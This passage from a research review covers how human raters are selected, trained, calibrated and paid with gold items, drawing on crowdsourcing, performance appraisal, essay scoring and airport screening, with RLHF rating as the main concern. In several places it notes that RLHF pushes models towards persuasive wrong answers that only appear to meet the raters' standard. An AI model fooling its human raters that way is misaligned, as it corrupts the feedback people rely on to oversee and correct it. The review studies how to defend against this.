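Gold scores can also determine the weight of a rater's labels. If there are two possible answers and raters make their mistakes independently, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is:

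w = ln(p/(1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, a rater who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and a rater who guesses gets 0. The first rater outvotes two raters of the second kind. The rater from the table, who is right on 95% of easy gold items, would get 2.94. The organiser would apply that weight to every label, including verdicts on persuasive wrong answers. The rater is right on only 40% of those, so the correct weight for them would be −0.41, which makes each verdict slight evidence for the opposite answer.

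A majority vote does not solve this. With three raters, the majority is right 99% of the time if each rater is right 95% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. *TAPE* used Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical model, which can estimate each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement. That reduces the need for gold items, but if most raters make the same mistake, the model will tend to treat that mistake as a sign of reliability.

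### Whether feedback on gold items improves the work

Raters may learn from gold items if they see the correct answer after each one. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe two earlier comparisons that found a benefit from training. Gadiraju and colleagues trained workers either before the job or whenever they made a mistake during it, on four kinds of task, including spotting spam and judging sentiment. Training improved performance by 5% and reduced the time taken by 40%. But they treated every question as a gold item, so they could correct any mistake, whereas in an ordinary project only a small share of the answers are known. Doroudi and colleagues (2016) gave workers difficult web-search problems and found that showing them expert examples first was an effective form of training. This agrees with Clark and colleagues' result that practice texts with explanations worked better than instructions.

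Hettiachchi and colleagues then ran their own larger comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers had to draw a box around every face in a picture. The 140 pictures had between one and 14 faces each. The score for a face was the area shared by the worker's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two covered, and a missed face scored zero. The researchers averaged these scores and expressed them as percentages.

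After submitting a gold picture, workers saw how many faces they had missed, how many of their boxes matched no face, how accurate the other boxes were, and the correct boxes beside their own. Each condition had a different group of workers. The table leaves out one variant of task splitting, which used the known answers to locate the faces and scored 67.5.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
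| Ordinary task, no visible gold | 73.7 |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low basic pay and a bonus for each correct box | 59.5 |
| Pictures split into tasks of up to three faces | 71.7 |
| Each worker continues the previous worker's boxes | 55.6 |
| Visible gold at the start only | 75.5 |
| Visible gold throughout, one for every four ordinary pictures | 75.5 |
| Visible gold often at first, then rarely | 75.7 |
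| Visible gold throughout, with a bonus for good scores | 74.7 |
| Visible gold with a running score, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

Visible gold added about two points, while none of the changes to pay or to the division of work did better than the ordinary task. The timing of the gold items made little difference to average quality but affected how quality changed over time. When workers received all the gold items at the start, quality declined as they did more pictures, just as it did without feedback, but it stayed steady when gold items continued to appear. The most economical schedule followed the Fibonacci sequence up to position 50, with gold at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, then one gold item for every 19 ordinary pictures. Over 100 pictures, this used 11 gold items, compared with 20 on the regular schedule.

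The last condition raised the score by another 3.6 points, but it made several changes at once. Workers could see their current score and whether it qualified them for a bonus. If they failed a gold picture, they immediately received another, and after three failures in a row they could be blocked. Most of the gain came on the pictures with the most faces, where ordinary workers had been least accurate.

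It isn't clear how much of this was learning. Many workers in the visible-gold conditions left after a few pictures, and Hettiachchi and colleagues think that quality checks drove some of them away. If the careless ones leave, the average rises even if nobody improves. Only 24 people worked on the ordinary task, and each could do as many pictures as they liked, so a few workers may have strongly influenced the average. Like a test containing only wrong answers, the score also penalises only one kind of mistake. It takes points off for missed faces but not for boxes drawn where there is no face, so workers could have scored higher just by drawing more boxes.

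The most useful finding for rater training is probably that quality declined without continuing feedback. This suggests that the effect of a single lesson at the start can wear off within the same job, although fatigue would produce a similar decline. The experiment included no later test, and the gold pictures required the same skill as the ordinary ones, so it cannot show whether the training transfers to a different kind of error.

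Feedback on a persuasive answer is also harder to give. A worker can see at a glance that a box is in the wrong place, but a rater who learns only that an answer was wrong may not know which step of the argument failed. Hettiachchi and colleagues expect that complex tasks will need explanations along with the correct answer. The Bloomberg managers already recommend giving raters a copy of each item they got wrong, a written explanation of the error, and a reference to the relevant rule or example in the guidelines.

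### Paying raters by their gold scores

Hettiachchi and colleagues found no significant difference between offering workers a bonus for good scores on gold items and warning them about bad ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied bonuses for raters who produce preference data for RLHF. They model this as a game between a company and a rater. The company cannot see how hard the rater works, so it pays a basic wage and adds a bonus if the rater's gold answers pass a test. The rater then chooses the level of effort that best balances pay against exertion.

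This makes extra gold items less valuable than you would expect from ordinary statistics. If raters always worked equally hard and comfortably above the required standard, uncertainty about whether they would pass would shrink exponentially with the number of gold items, n. But a more exact test lets raters work closer to the minimum with little risk of failing, and many will do so. Liu and colleagues prove that if the company wants to keep effort at the ideal level, the variance of the pass-or-fail result can shrink only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from ten gold items to 100 therefore cuts the variance to roughly a fifth.

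Their theory also leads them to two requirements for gold items. The correct answer should be as certain as possible, because raters may reasonably disagree about which of two good answers they prefer. The items should also look like the ordinary ones, so that raters treat them in the same way. To find such items automatically, Liu and colleagues use a reward model. If it gives probability q that people will prefer the first response, its certainty is:

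c = 2|q − ½|

This measure of the reward model's certainty ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The organiser selects the items with the highest values. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model's choice matched the recorded human preference more than 90% of the time for the 10% of items with the highest certainty.

They tried the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person saw nine pairs of responses and chose the safer one in each pair. Two pairs were gold items, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic pay. For 45 people, the gold items were ordinary-looking pairs chosen by certainty. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys.

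| Type of gold item | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both gold items right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one gold item wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking items separated better raters from worse ones by about 11 points, compared with seven for the instructions. This is some evidence that gold items work better when they require the same judgement as the real task, although the groups were small and each person's accuracy was measured on seven pairs. It does not show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered one. With only two gold items, a person who guesses on both also has a one in four chance of earning the bonus.

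Selecting items by certainty favours pairs in which the better response is obvious, which is a drawback when the concern is persuasive wrong answers. In this experiment, even the seven ordinary pairs had fairly clear answers. A more serious problem is that a reward model trained on the verdicts of misled raters may assign high confidence to a fluent wrong answer, and the organiser would then pay raters for agreeing with it. Checking the model's choices against recorded human preferences would not reveal the error if those preferences contain the same mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts could review the selected items afterwards, which should remove some of these cases if the experts check the facts independently.

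The theory also attributes poor labels mainly to a lack of effort. In one version, a rater is either fully committed or choosing at random, and the contract is meant to encourage commitment. This doesn't fit Wen and colleagues' raters, who spent at least as long on the more misleading answers and still accepted more of them, though it may describe people who hurry through badly paid work. A bonus can reward raters for using a skill they have, but they won't learn from the bonus alone which part of a convincing argument is false.

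### How language-model projects qualify raters

Recent projects generally combine a gold test with training. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, 70 people applied to rate answers. The organisers chose among them by how closely their ratings matched the gold ones, how clearly they justified their choices and how well they knew the subject. Those chosen then rated and ranked another 100 gold items, and only those who agreed closely enough with the experts moved on to live work. A test of 100 items measures overall accuracy quite well, as the calculation above shows.

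*Eye of Judgement* (2025) describes an examination for raters of Russian-language models. Supervisors in each subject prepared the tasks and reference answers with comments, and candidates needed a match of 0.7 to pass. The Bangladesh project required a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.65 means agreeing on 82.5% of items. All 14 raters passed, with kappas from 0.66 to 0.81.

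*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) used the kind of test worked out above while building a collection of student questions to find out whether AI tutors help people learn or just give them answers. Six undergraduates checked that the questions were scientifically sound, after scoring at least 80% on a ten-item test and completing a calibration round. Later, 24 Prolific workers with science or engineering degrees labelled the questions after passing a quiz with the same pass mark. A candidate with a 70% chance of getting each item right would pass the ten-item test more than a third of the time, although the calibration round might correct some of the remaining misunderstandings.

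Agreement between raters, measured by a version of kappa for groups, was 0.82 among the undergraduates, 0.74 among doctoral students who judged which teaching risk each question involved, and 0.69 among the Prolific workers. Hazra and colleagues attribute the decline to harder judgements and the workers' lack of expertise. Raters can also agree because they fell for the same persuasive wrong answer, so agreement does not establish accuracy.

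The largest of these projects, described in *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), collected more than 80,000 ratings of how closely AI answers in 47 language varieties resembled those of a native speaker. The team screened over 1,000 raters with test items, and trained one or two experts for each language to provide gold labels and give the other raters feedback. Raters used a five-point scale to score how well an answer's tone suited the local culture. In a pilot on five languages, two raters' scores for tone were within one point of each other 75% of the time, compared with 84% for the same languages in the main project.

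The increase can't be credited to screening or feedback alone, because the team had also improved the prompts, guidelines and rating software in the meantime. Agreement in Italian fell from 79% to 71%. Agreement on factual accuracy in the local context, the quality closest to correctness, was 78% in both the pilot and the main project, although the main project covered many more languages. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because two people who chose scores at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

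A rater's overall agreement with gold labels does not separate hits from false alarms, so a cautious rater and a discerning one may qualify with the same score. It also does not measure how well a rater handles persuasive wrong answers unless the organiser has included them and scored them separately. A single test cannot show whether raters keep their skill or can apply it to a new model that makes different mistakes.

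*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports measurements from before and after rater training. Seven raters coded a shared calibration set, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then coded again. The researchers compared both rounds with three experts' labels. Raters may do better the second time partly because they remember what the workshop decided about particular items.

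Gold tests also assume that the organiser's answer is right. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' judgement to new cases, raters who supply independent evidence about facts, and raters who have authority to decide because they represent the public. Testing raters against the designers' labels fits the first role, in which any departure from the designers' view counts as an error. Raters who look for persuasive wrong answers are in the second role, because they are most useful when they notice an error that the designers missed. If the answer key contains that error, a gold test can lead organisers to dismiss the raters who noticed it. Organisers can reduce this risk by letting raters challenge a gold answer, as Hettiachchi and colleagues propose for visible gold. Raters cannot challenge a hidden item, because they never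 learn that they were marked wrong on it.

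## Teaching a common standard to appraisal and essay raters

Raters have to learn a standard before gold items can test them against it. Psychologists studied how to teach such standards long before language models existed, mainly for performance appraisal, in which supervisors score employees on qualities such as leadership or decisiveness. Examination boards also need to teach a common standard to the people who mark essays and spoken answers, because a candidate's mark should not depend on who gives it.

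### Why teaching raters to avoid errors backfired

Early courses, known as rater error training, described errors such as leniency and halo and told raters to avoid them. Leniency means giving marks that are generally too high. Halo means letting one good trait raise the marks for others, as when an employee's charm improves their mark for analysis. Researchers counted the training as a success if average marks fell and the marks for different qualities became less alike.

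These patterns are not always errors, because some employees are good at everything. Suppose an employee deserves 4 for analysis, 4 for leadership and 5 for decisiveness. An untrained rater gives 5, 5 and 5, which is off by two points in total. After error training, the same rater spreads the marks out and gives 4, 2 and 3. The signs of leniency and halo are gone, but the marks are now off by four points.

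Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that error training reduced leniency and halo but also made ratings less accurate. The raters had learned to give lower and more varied marks without learning to judge the work any better. Bernardin and Buckley (1981) added that error training makes its purpose obvious, so participants may give the ratings they think the experimenter wants.

*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) compared error training with accuracy training, using 108 raters. Error training reduced halo but did not make the ratings more accurate, and adding it to accuracy training made the ratings worse. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles from three psychology journals and found that researchers disagreed about what rating errors were and how to measure them.

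Raters of AI answers could easily receive the same kind of advice, which names errors to avoid. If an instructor warns them not to be swayed by length or a confident tone, they can comply by marking down every long or confident answer, including the correct ones.

### Frame-of-reference training

Bernardin and Buckley proposed a different kind of course in 1981. In frame-of-reference training, raters learn what good and bad performance look like on each quality, so that they all judge by the same standard. A typical session takes about 45 minutes:

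1. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality, or "dimension", and the description of each level on its scale.
2. The trainer gives examples of behaviour at different levels. For leadership, stating the purpose of a meeting and asking the employee for input would both count in a manager's favour.
3. Raters watch a practice video of someone who does well on some dimensions and badly on others, and score it.
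4. They write their scores on a board and discuss the differences.
5. The trainer reveals the experts' scores and explains the reasons for each one.

Researchers later pooled four experiments that used this procedure, with 471 undergraduates. A random 302 received the training, and the other 169 spent the same amount of time on definitions and a general video about appraisal. All of them then rated two executives, one strong and one weak, each filmed playing a sales manager in a meeting with a subordinate.

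The trained and untrained groups gave the strong executive similar marks, but the untrained group gave the weak one higher marks on most dimensions. The difference between the two executives accounted for 54.6% of the variation in trained raters' marks and 33.5% in untrained raters' marks. Training therefore did more than make raters stricter, because that would have lowered the strong executive's marks too. But there were only two videos, and the researchers had chosen them partly because the good and bad behaviour was easy to see. The untrained group also had no practice video, so practice alone may explain some of the difference between the groups.

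The benefit of training may depend on the form that raters learned to use. Pulakos tested training for two kinds of rating form, one describing levels of performance and the other listing behaviours to observe. For the form listing behaviours, only the training designed for it made ratings more accurate. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* also reports that raters agreed more when their training matched their form. If changing the form weakens the effect, raters of AI answers may need new training whenever the rating task changes.

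### Measuring accuracy against expert scores

To tell whether ratings became more accurate, researchers need to know the right ratings. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979) used five- to nine-minute videos in which actors followed scripts written to show a realistic level of performance on each dimension. In the pooled experiments, three experienced assessors scored each video separately and then agreed on a final score. Researchers call these expert scores "true scores", although they are only as accurate as the experts, who sometimes disagree.

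There are two main ways to compare a rater with the true scores. The first measures distance. If x is the rater's score, t is the true score, and there are n employees and k dimensions, the average squared distance is:

D² = (1/nk) Σ (x − t)²

Cronbach showed in 1955 that this total splits into four parts. Elevation is the error in the rater's overall average, which includes general leniency. Differential elevation is the error in how employees compare overall. Stereotype accuracy is the error in how the dimensions compare across the whole group. Differential accuracy is the remaining error, in judging which employee is strong on which dimension. Lower values are better for all four, including the two called "accuracy".

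The second way, Borman's differential accuracy, uses correlation. For each dimension, researchers correlate the rater's scores with the true scores across employees, and then average the results. Higher values are better. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented example with three employees and one dimension:

| | Employee A | Employee B | Employee C | Average distance from true score | Correlation with true scores |
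|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 2 | 3 | 4 | | |
| First rater | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second rater | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The first rater is lenient but puts the employees in the right order. The second is closer on average but ranks the weakest employee above the middle one. For RLHF, the first rater would be more useful, because leniency towards both answers in a pair cancels out.

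Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) combined the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*. They compared how four kinds of training, including error training and frame-of-reference training, affected halo, leniency, the accuracy of ratings and the accuracy of observation. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated this meta-analysis in *Rater training revisited*, with more than four times as many studies, and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. The gain was largest on Borman's differential accuracy and on behavioural accuracy, which concerns what raters noticed and remembered about the behaviour.

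This is encouraging because leniency doesn't affect Borman's measure. A course that only made raters stricter would change neither that measure nor d′. So frame-of-reference training appears to improve discrimination, at least on the videos that researchers use.

It is less clear which part of the training improves accuracy. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) argue in *Rater training* that weak comparison groups in earlier experiments made it easy to show an improvement. Using a stricter comparison, they found that repeated practice at rating improved accuracy. In *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback on the Accuracy* of observations and ratings, Cesare and Dickinson (1995) varied both the training method and the amount of practice, and found that frame-of-reference training still gave the most accurate ratings.

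Frame-of-reference training does not always work. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, a study of surgical assessments, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive the training or no training, then had them assess trainees stitching and tying knots. The training had no significant effect on the quality of the assessments. The surgeons may already have shared a standard for such a familiar task, but the study was also small enough that it could have missed a modest benefit.

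### Calibration in essay and speaking examinations

Examination boards apply similar training on a much larger scale. *Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) describes the system at Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the TOEFL English test and the GRE graduate admissions test. Raters first study scored sample answers and learn the reason for each score. They then score practice answers and compare their marks with the experts'. Finally, they take a calibration test alone. Anyone who fails gets more training and one more attempt, and a second failure bars them from scoring that shift. Everyone recalibrates at the start of every shift.

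Raters then work in teams of six to ten under an experienced leader, who re-marks a random sample of their work and discusses any errors with them. They also score some answers whose correct scores are already known, without being told which ones they are. ETS calls these "validity responses", and they serve the same purpose as gold items in crowd work. At least two experts must independently verify each known score. ETS chooses clear examples of each score level, which McClellan acknowledges leaves out borderline cases. To cover those, two raters score a random sample of ordinary answers, but this checks only whether they agree.

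The calibration test predicts later performance. For *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring Accuracy* (2011), Ricker-Pedley had 45 raters score 75 calibration essays and then 100 more, all with established scores. Raters who did better on the first set also did better on the second. A ten-essay test gave the same pass or fail result as the full set 87% of the time. Short tests did better here than the calculation for gold items might suggest, but both sets of essays answered the same GRE question.

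Davis (2014) found that training brought raters of a speaking test closer to the reference scores, while further experience added little. Training can also reduce the influence of raters' backgrounds. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment*, 82 untrained raters scored 112 recordings of TOEFL candidates. Their backgrounds and attitudes, above all whether they were native speakers, partly explained about 20% of the variation in their scores. A short online course greatly reduced this influence among the unusually severe or lenient raters chosen for further study. Extreme raters tend to move towards the average when they rate again, so some of the improvement might have happened without the course.

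*TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how ETS now scores the writing and speaking tasks with both human raters and automated systems that learn from human scores. This makes rater training more important, because any habit that raters share can pass into the software, as it can into a reward model. Raters still have to pass a calibration test at the start of each session for the type of task they will score.

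### How long the standard lasts

Sulsky and Day (1994), in *Effects of Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy Under Alternative Time Delays*, randomly assigned 150 people to frame-of-reference or minimal training. One group watched and rated the performances right after training, a second watched them right after training but rated them two days later, and a third did both two days later. The second group's delay tested memory of the performances, and the third group's tested memory of the training. The results generally fitted the idea that trained raters sort what they see into levels of performance, but they varied with the delay and the measure of accuracy.

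*Frame of reference rater training issues* reports that training still improved accuracy after two weeks. Trained raters also recalled more of the behaviour they had seen, but the quality of their recall improved only when the training included separate practice in observation.

Raters also apply the standard as they work between training sessions, which may help them remember it. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each. The effect of calibration on the first day lasted for at least three days of scoring, and the researchers concluded that daily calibration might be unnecessary. However, Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, found that accuracy on live GRE work fell as the number of days between sessions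 increased. *Applying Cognitive Theory to the Human Essay Rating Process* (2020) found the same decline for TOEFL essays, both on calibration sets and on essays with known scores hidden among live ones. An organiser who calls raters back only when a new AI model is ready would therefore have more reason to recalibrate them than one who employs them every day.

Large differences between raters persist for months and years after training. Eckes cites studies, including Lumley and McNamara (1995), in which some raters remained more severe than others after training, and another in which such differences lasted for three years within groups of raters. In a more recent experiment, 20 raters scored the speech of 300 candidates before, soon after and long after a training programme. Training made them more consistent and more similar in severity, but the gains might fade without further training,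 and experienced raters benefited less than new ones.

Differences among raters can persist even as individual raters' rankings change. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014. A rater's severity and consistency in one year poorly predicted their severity and consistency in the next. A rater's good score on an old test is therefore weak evidence of how they rate now.

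Eckes quotes McNamara's advice to make each rater consistent and then correct for the remaining differences statistically. Examination researchers often do this with a many-facet Rasch model:

ln(Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that the candidate receives mark k, and Pₖ₋₁ the probability of the mark just below it. B is the candidate's ability, D the difficulty of the task, C the severity of the rater, and Fₖ the difficulty of reaching mark k from the one below. Once the model has estimated C, it can adjust the score of a candidate who had a severe rater. This works if the rater is equally severe with everyone. A persuasive wrong answer misleads a rater on that answer in particular, so correcting for the rater's general severity would not remove the mistake.

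### Feedback reports for individual raters

Raters can use the same statistics to see where their own marks are biased. Wigglesworth (1993), in *Exploring bias analysis as a tool for improving rater consistency*, calculated whether each rater was unusually harsh or lenient on particular criteria, or on one of two versions of a speaking test. The raters saw their own results and then scored another round, which Wigglesworth analysed the same way.

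Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, added a comparison group by randomly assigning 93 people with no rating experience to receive no feedback, one feedback report or two. Feedback reduced excessive severity and leniency and helped raters keep that improvement. Raters who received a single report also kept a reduction in "misfit", meaning scores that differ erratically from the model's predictions for that rater. Huang and Chen suggest that such reports could be part of online or face-to-face training.

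The timing of feedback may also matter. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites Knoch (2011) for the advice to give feedback immediately after rating. Raters who score too harshly can still learn to be more generous from a report that arrives weeks later, but by then raters who accepted a persuasive wrong answer may have forgotten why they believed it.

### Essays written to please the rater

Rater training in these fields mostly teaches people to agree with experts about work that nobody designed to mislead them. Actors in the appraisal videos follow scripts written to show a chosen level of performance, and examination boards select clear examples of each mark. RLHF, by contrast, pushes the model towards answers that appear to meet the raters' standard, whether or not they do.

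Examinations have a milder version of this problem, because candidates also want high marks and may learn tricks to get them. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, used software to look for "shell language" in GRE essays. This is ready-made wording that candidates can memorise before they see the question, and it gives an essay the shape of an argument without adding content.

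Length may also mislead raters. *Wordiness* (Powers, 2005) reviewed the relationship between the length and quality of written answers and proposed ways to test whether length distorts marks. Later researchers studied a large set of texts scored by highly trained raters and found that longer texts received higher marks, even after controlling for the writer's command of the language. Training had evidently not stopped raters from responding to length, or to something that goes with it. This need not be a mistake, since a writer needs some space to develop a point of view, and a longer essay may be better. Raters of AI answers have the same difficulty, because extra detail can make an answer more useful or just more impressive.

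The clearest case of essays built to exploit a scoring standard comes from the BABEL Generator, a program that critics of automated scoring wrote to produce long, meaningless essays full of rare words. An automated ETS scorer gave these essays high marks, partly because it used length and vocabulary as signs of quality. Human raters would probably have noticed that the essays made no sense. McClellan describes automated scorers of the period as very accurate at matching human marks on candidates' work, so close agreement with trained raters on ordinary essays had not protected the scorer from essays designed to fool it.

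## Planted test items in airport screening and phishing training

Smugglers and email scammers try to trick the person checking, which few exam candidates do. Airports and large employers therefore plant harmless imitations of real threats in their staff's ordinary work, and tell staff at once when they miss one. These imitations are a kind of gold item. The main difference from crowd labelling is that real threats are very rare, which changes how people search.

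### Threat Image Projection

Threat Image Projection (TIP) is software in airport X-ray machines that shows screeners artificial threats during routine work. For cabin baggage, it inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb at a random position in the image of a passenger's bag. For hold baggage, where screeners often work out of passengers' sight, it can show a complete image of a bag that isn't there. A screener who raises the alarm in time scores a hit and sees a message confirming it. The software also notifies screeners when they miss a planted image or stop a bag without one.

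Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, examined whether scores on planted threat images are good enough to judge individual screeners. In their first study, 333 cabin screeners saw about one planted image for every 50 bags over seven months. If the scores reflected skill, screeners who did well on even days should also have done well on odd days. The correlation between even-day and odd-day scores was only 0.19 for one month of data and 0.33 for all seven. The screeners had already worked with the same standard set of images for several weeks, and hit rates were so high that scores differed little between screeners.

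The second study tested 74 hold baggage screeners on a harder set of about a thousand images. The correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six months. Easy planted items therefore did not separate good screeners from weak ones in real work, as the calculations for easy gold items would predict.

Half the images in the harder set showed harmless bags, so Hofer and Schwaninger could also measure false alarms. This is more difficult with cabin baggage, because when a screener raises an alarm on a bag with no planted image, the software records it the same way whether the screener found a real weapon or made a mistake. Alarms on such bags ranged from 0% for one screener to 19% for another, which suggests that some screeners were much more willing to stop a bag. An organiser who plants wrong answers among AI output would have the same difficulty, because nobody knows whether a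 rater was right to reject an ordinary answer. The organiser could solve this by also planting answers known to be correct.

### Why people miss rare targets

Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target, and people miss a larger share of targets when prevalence is low. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching simulated baggage missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues found the same prevalence effect among airport security officers in 2013, and other researchers have found it among radiologists.

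In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but the threshold almost certainly does rise.

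The shift is reasonable for someone who just wants to be right as often as possible. If p is the share of items with a target, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes, under the same bell-curve assumptions as d′, is:

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

When half the bags contain a threat, a screener with a d′ of 2 makes the fewest errors with the threshold c at 0, and misses 16% of threats. When one bag in ten contains a threat, the best c is 1.10, and the screener misses 54% of threats. Misses and false alarms together then affect 7% of bags, compared with 16% if the screener had kept c at 0.

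Airports don't want screeners to work this way, because a missed bomb does far more harm than an unnecessary search. Raters who earn a bonus for each correct verdict on a mostly correct AI would have the same incentive to let errors through. This is an inference from the theory, since none of these experiments used AI output. It also applies only where raters accept or reject single answers, because a rater choosing the better of two answers can't accept both.

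### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. Only one increased detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It broke up long stretches of searching, in which targets were rare and people got no feedback, with short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether each answer was right. The bursts also increased false alarms, so they worked at least partly by making people more willing to report a target.

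Caruso and colleagues attribute the effect to how people estimated the frequency of targets. People received feedback only during the bursts, so they based their estimate on the bursts and carried it into the next stretch. Constant feedback has the opposite effect. When targets are rare, nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find, and people become even less inclined to report anything. In the combined data, the shift was almost one standard deviation larger with feedback after every item than with no feedback.

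Raters who never learn whether they were right may not show the prevalence effect at all. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people who received feedback missed targets more often when the targets were rare, but there was no reliable effect without feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even widen their idea of the target as it becomes rarer and start to include doubtful cases. Raters of a very accurate model might do the same and reject answers for trivial faults.

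TIP gives screeners feedback on only some bags. A screener gets no message after correctly passing an ordinary bag, so most messages are about threats, as in the bursts. That may help keep screeners alert, but one planted image in 50 bags is a prevalence of only 2%, within the range where most experiments have found the effect.

The same arithmetic applies to AI answers. If a model is wrong once in every 100 answers, an organiser would have to add ten planted errors per 100 ordinary answers to raise the share of wrong ones to 10%, and 98 to raise it to half. Gold items at the 5% rate that Tseng and colleagues recommend would raise it to only about 6%, even if every gold item were wrong. Keeping the share as high as in a burst permanently would take up about half the raters' work. Short bursts would take less of their time, but raters would probably reject more correct answers afterwards.

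Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, show how much training with a high proportion of weapons can increase false alarms. They trained people on simulated bags of which 100%, 50% or 20% contained a weapon, then tested everyone on bags of which 20% did. In one experiment, the test used a new kind of weapon. People who had trained only on bags with weapons found more of the new weapons, but raised false alarms on 42% of harmless bags, compared with 19% for those who had trained at 50% and 2% for those who had trained at 20%.

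People in the 100% group had also seen more weapons during training, which might explain their higher hit rate. When Madhavan and colleagues showed every group the same number of weapons, the hit rates no longer differed, but the 100% group still raised more false alarms. This is the clearest experimental reason not to train raters only on wrong answers.

Money may be better spent on a second reader than on planted test items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted "catch trials" against double screening, in which two people check each image, and the catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening. But two readers of AI answers might both believe the same persuasive error, which is less likely with a shadow on an X-ray.

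### From familiar threats to unfamiliar ones

Screeners can't practise on every possible weapon, so it matters whether their skill transfers to weapons they haven't seen. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had 16 young adults search X-ray images for knives over five sessions of 300 images each. A fifth of the images contained a knife, and participants received feedback after every response. The first four sessions used the same four knives, and the fifth used four that looked different.

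| | First session | Fourth session | Fifth session, new knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives found | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| False alarms | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

In the study by McCarley and colleagues, a little over half the gain in hits from practice remained when people had to find new knives. False alarms did not rise, so people had become better at telling knives from harmless items. Eye tracking showed that practice did not make them more likely to look at the knife, but it did make them more likely to recognise it once they had looked. This was near transfer, because the new targets were also knives.

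Researchers then tested transfer with working screeners at two European airports. One group at each airport trained for about 20 minutes a week on adaptive software, which started with threats in an easily recognised position and moved on to rotated or partly hidden ones as each screener improved. The other group spent about the same time on ordinary training software. In the test, screeners saw 128 bags, each once with a threat and once without. Half of the threats were in the adaptive software's library, and each of the rest was similar in shape to one that was.

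After three months, the adaptive group's d′ at the first airport had risen by 1.19 standard deviations for threats from the library and 0.92 for the similar ones. At the second airport, the gains were 1.77 and 1.24. Ordinary software produced no gain at the first airport and small gains at the second. Screeners were initially much worse at finding homemade bombs than guns. After six months of adaptive training, they found both about equally well, so they had evidently missed the bombs because they didn't know what to look for.

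The training carried over less well to knives. At the first airport, screeners did not get significantly better at finding the knives outside the library during those three months. The researchers acknowledge that transfer may have depended on new items closely resembling the trained ones. Smith and colleagues (2005) had found that performance fell sharply when new images from the same categories replaced the trained ones. This suggests that practice on one invented citation may help raters with another that looks much like it, but it gives little reason to expect help with an unrelated technique.

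Teaching people what harmless items look like may help them spot threats. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of permitted object and no weapons, on the idea that anything they did not recognise would stand out. Across four experiments, they could search effectively this way. The approach is attractive when nobody can predict the threats, but it may suit AI answers less well because a persuasive wrong answer has most of the features of a good one.

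### Fake scam emails at UC San Diego Health

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, and only those who click the link see a page that explains the mistake and how to avoid it.

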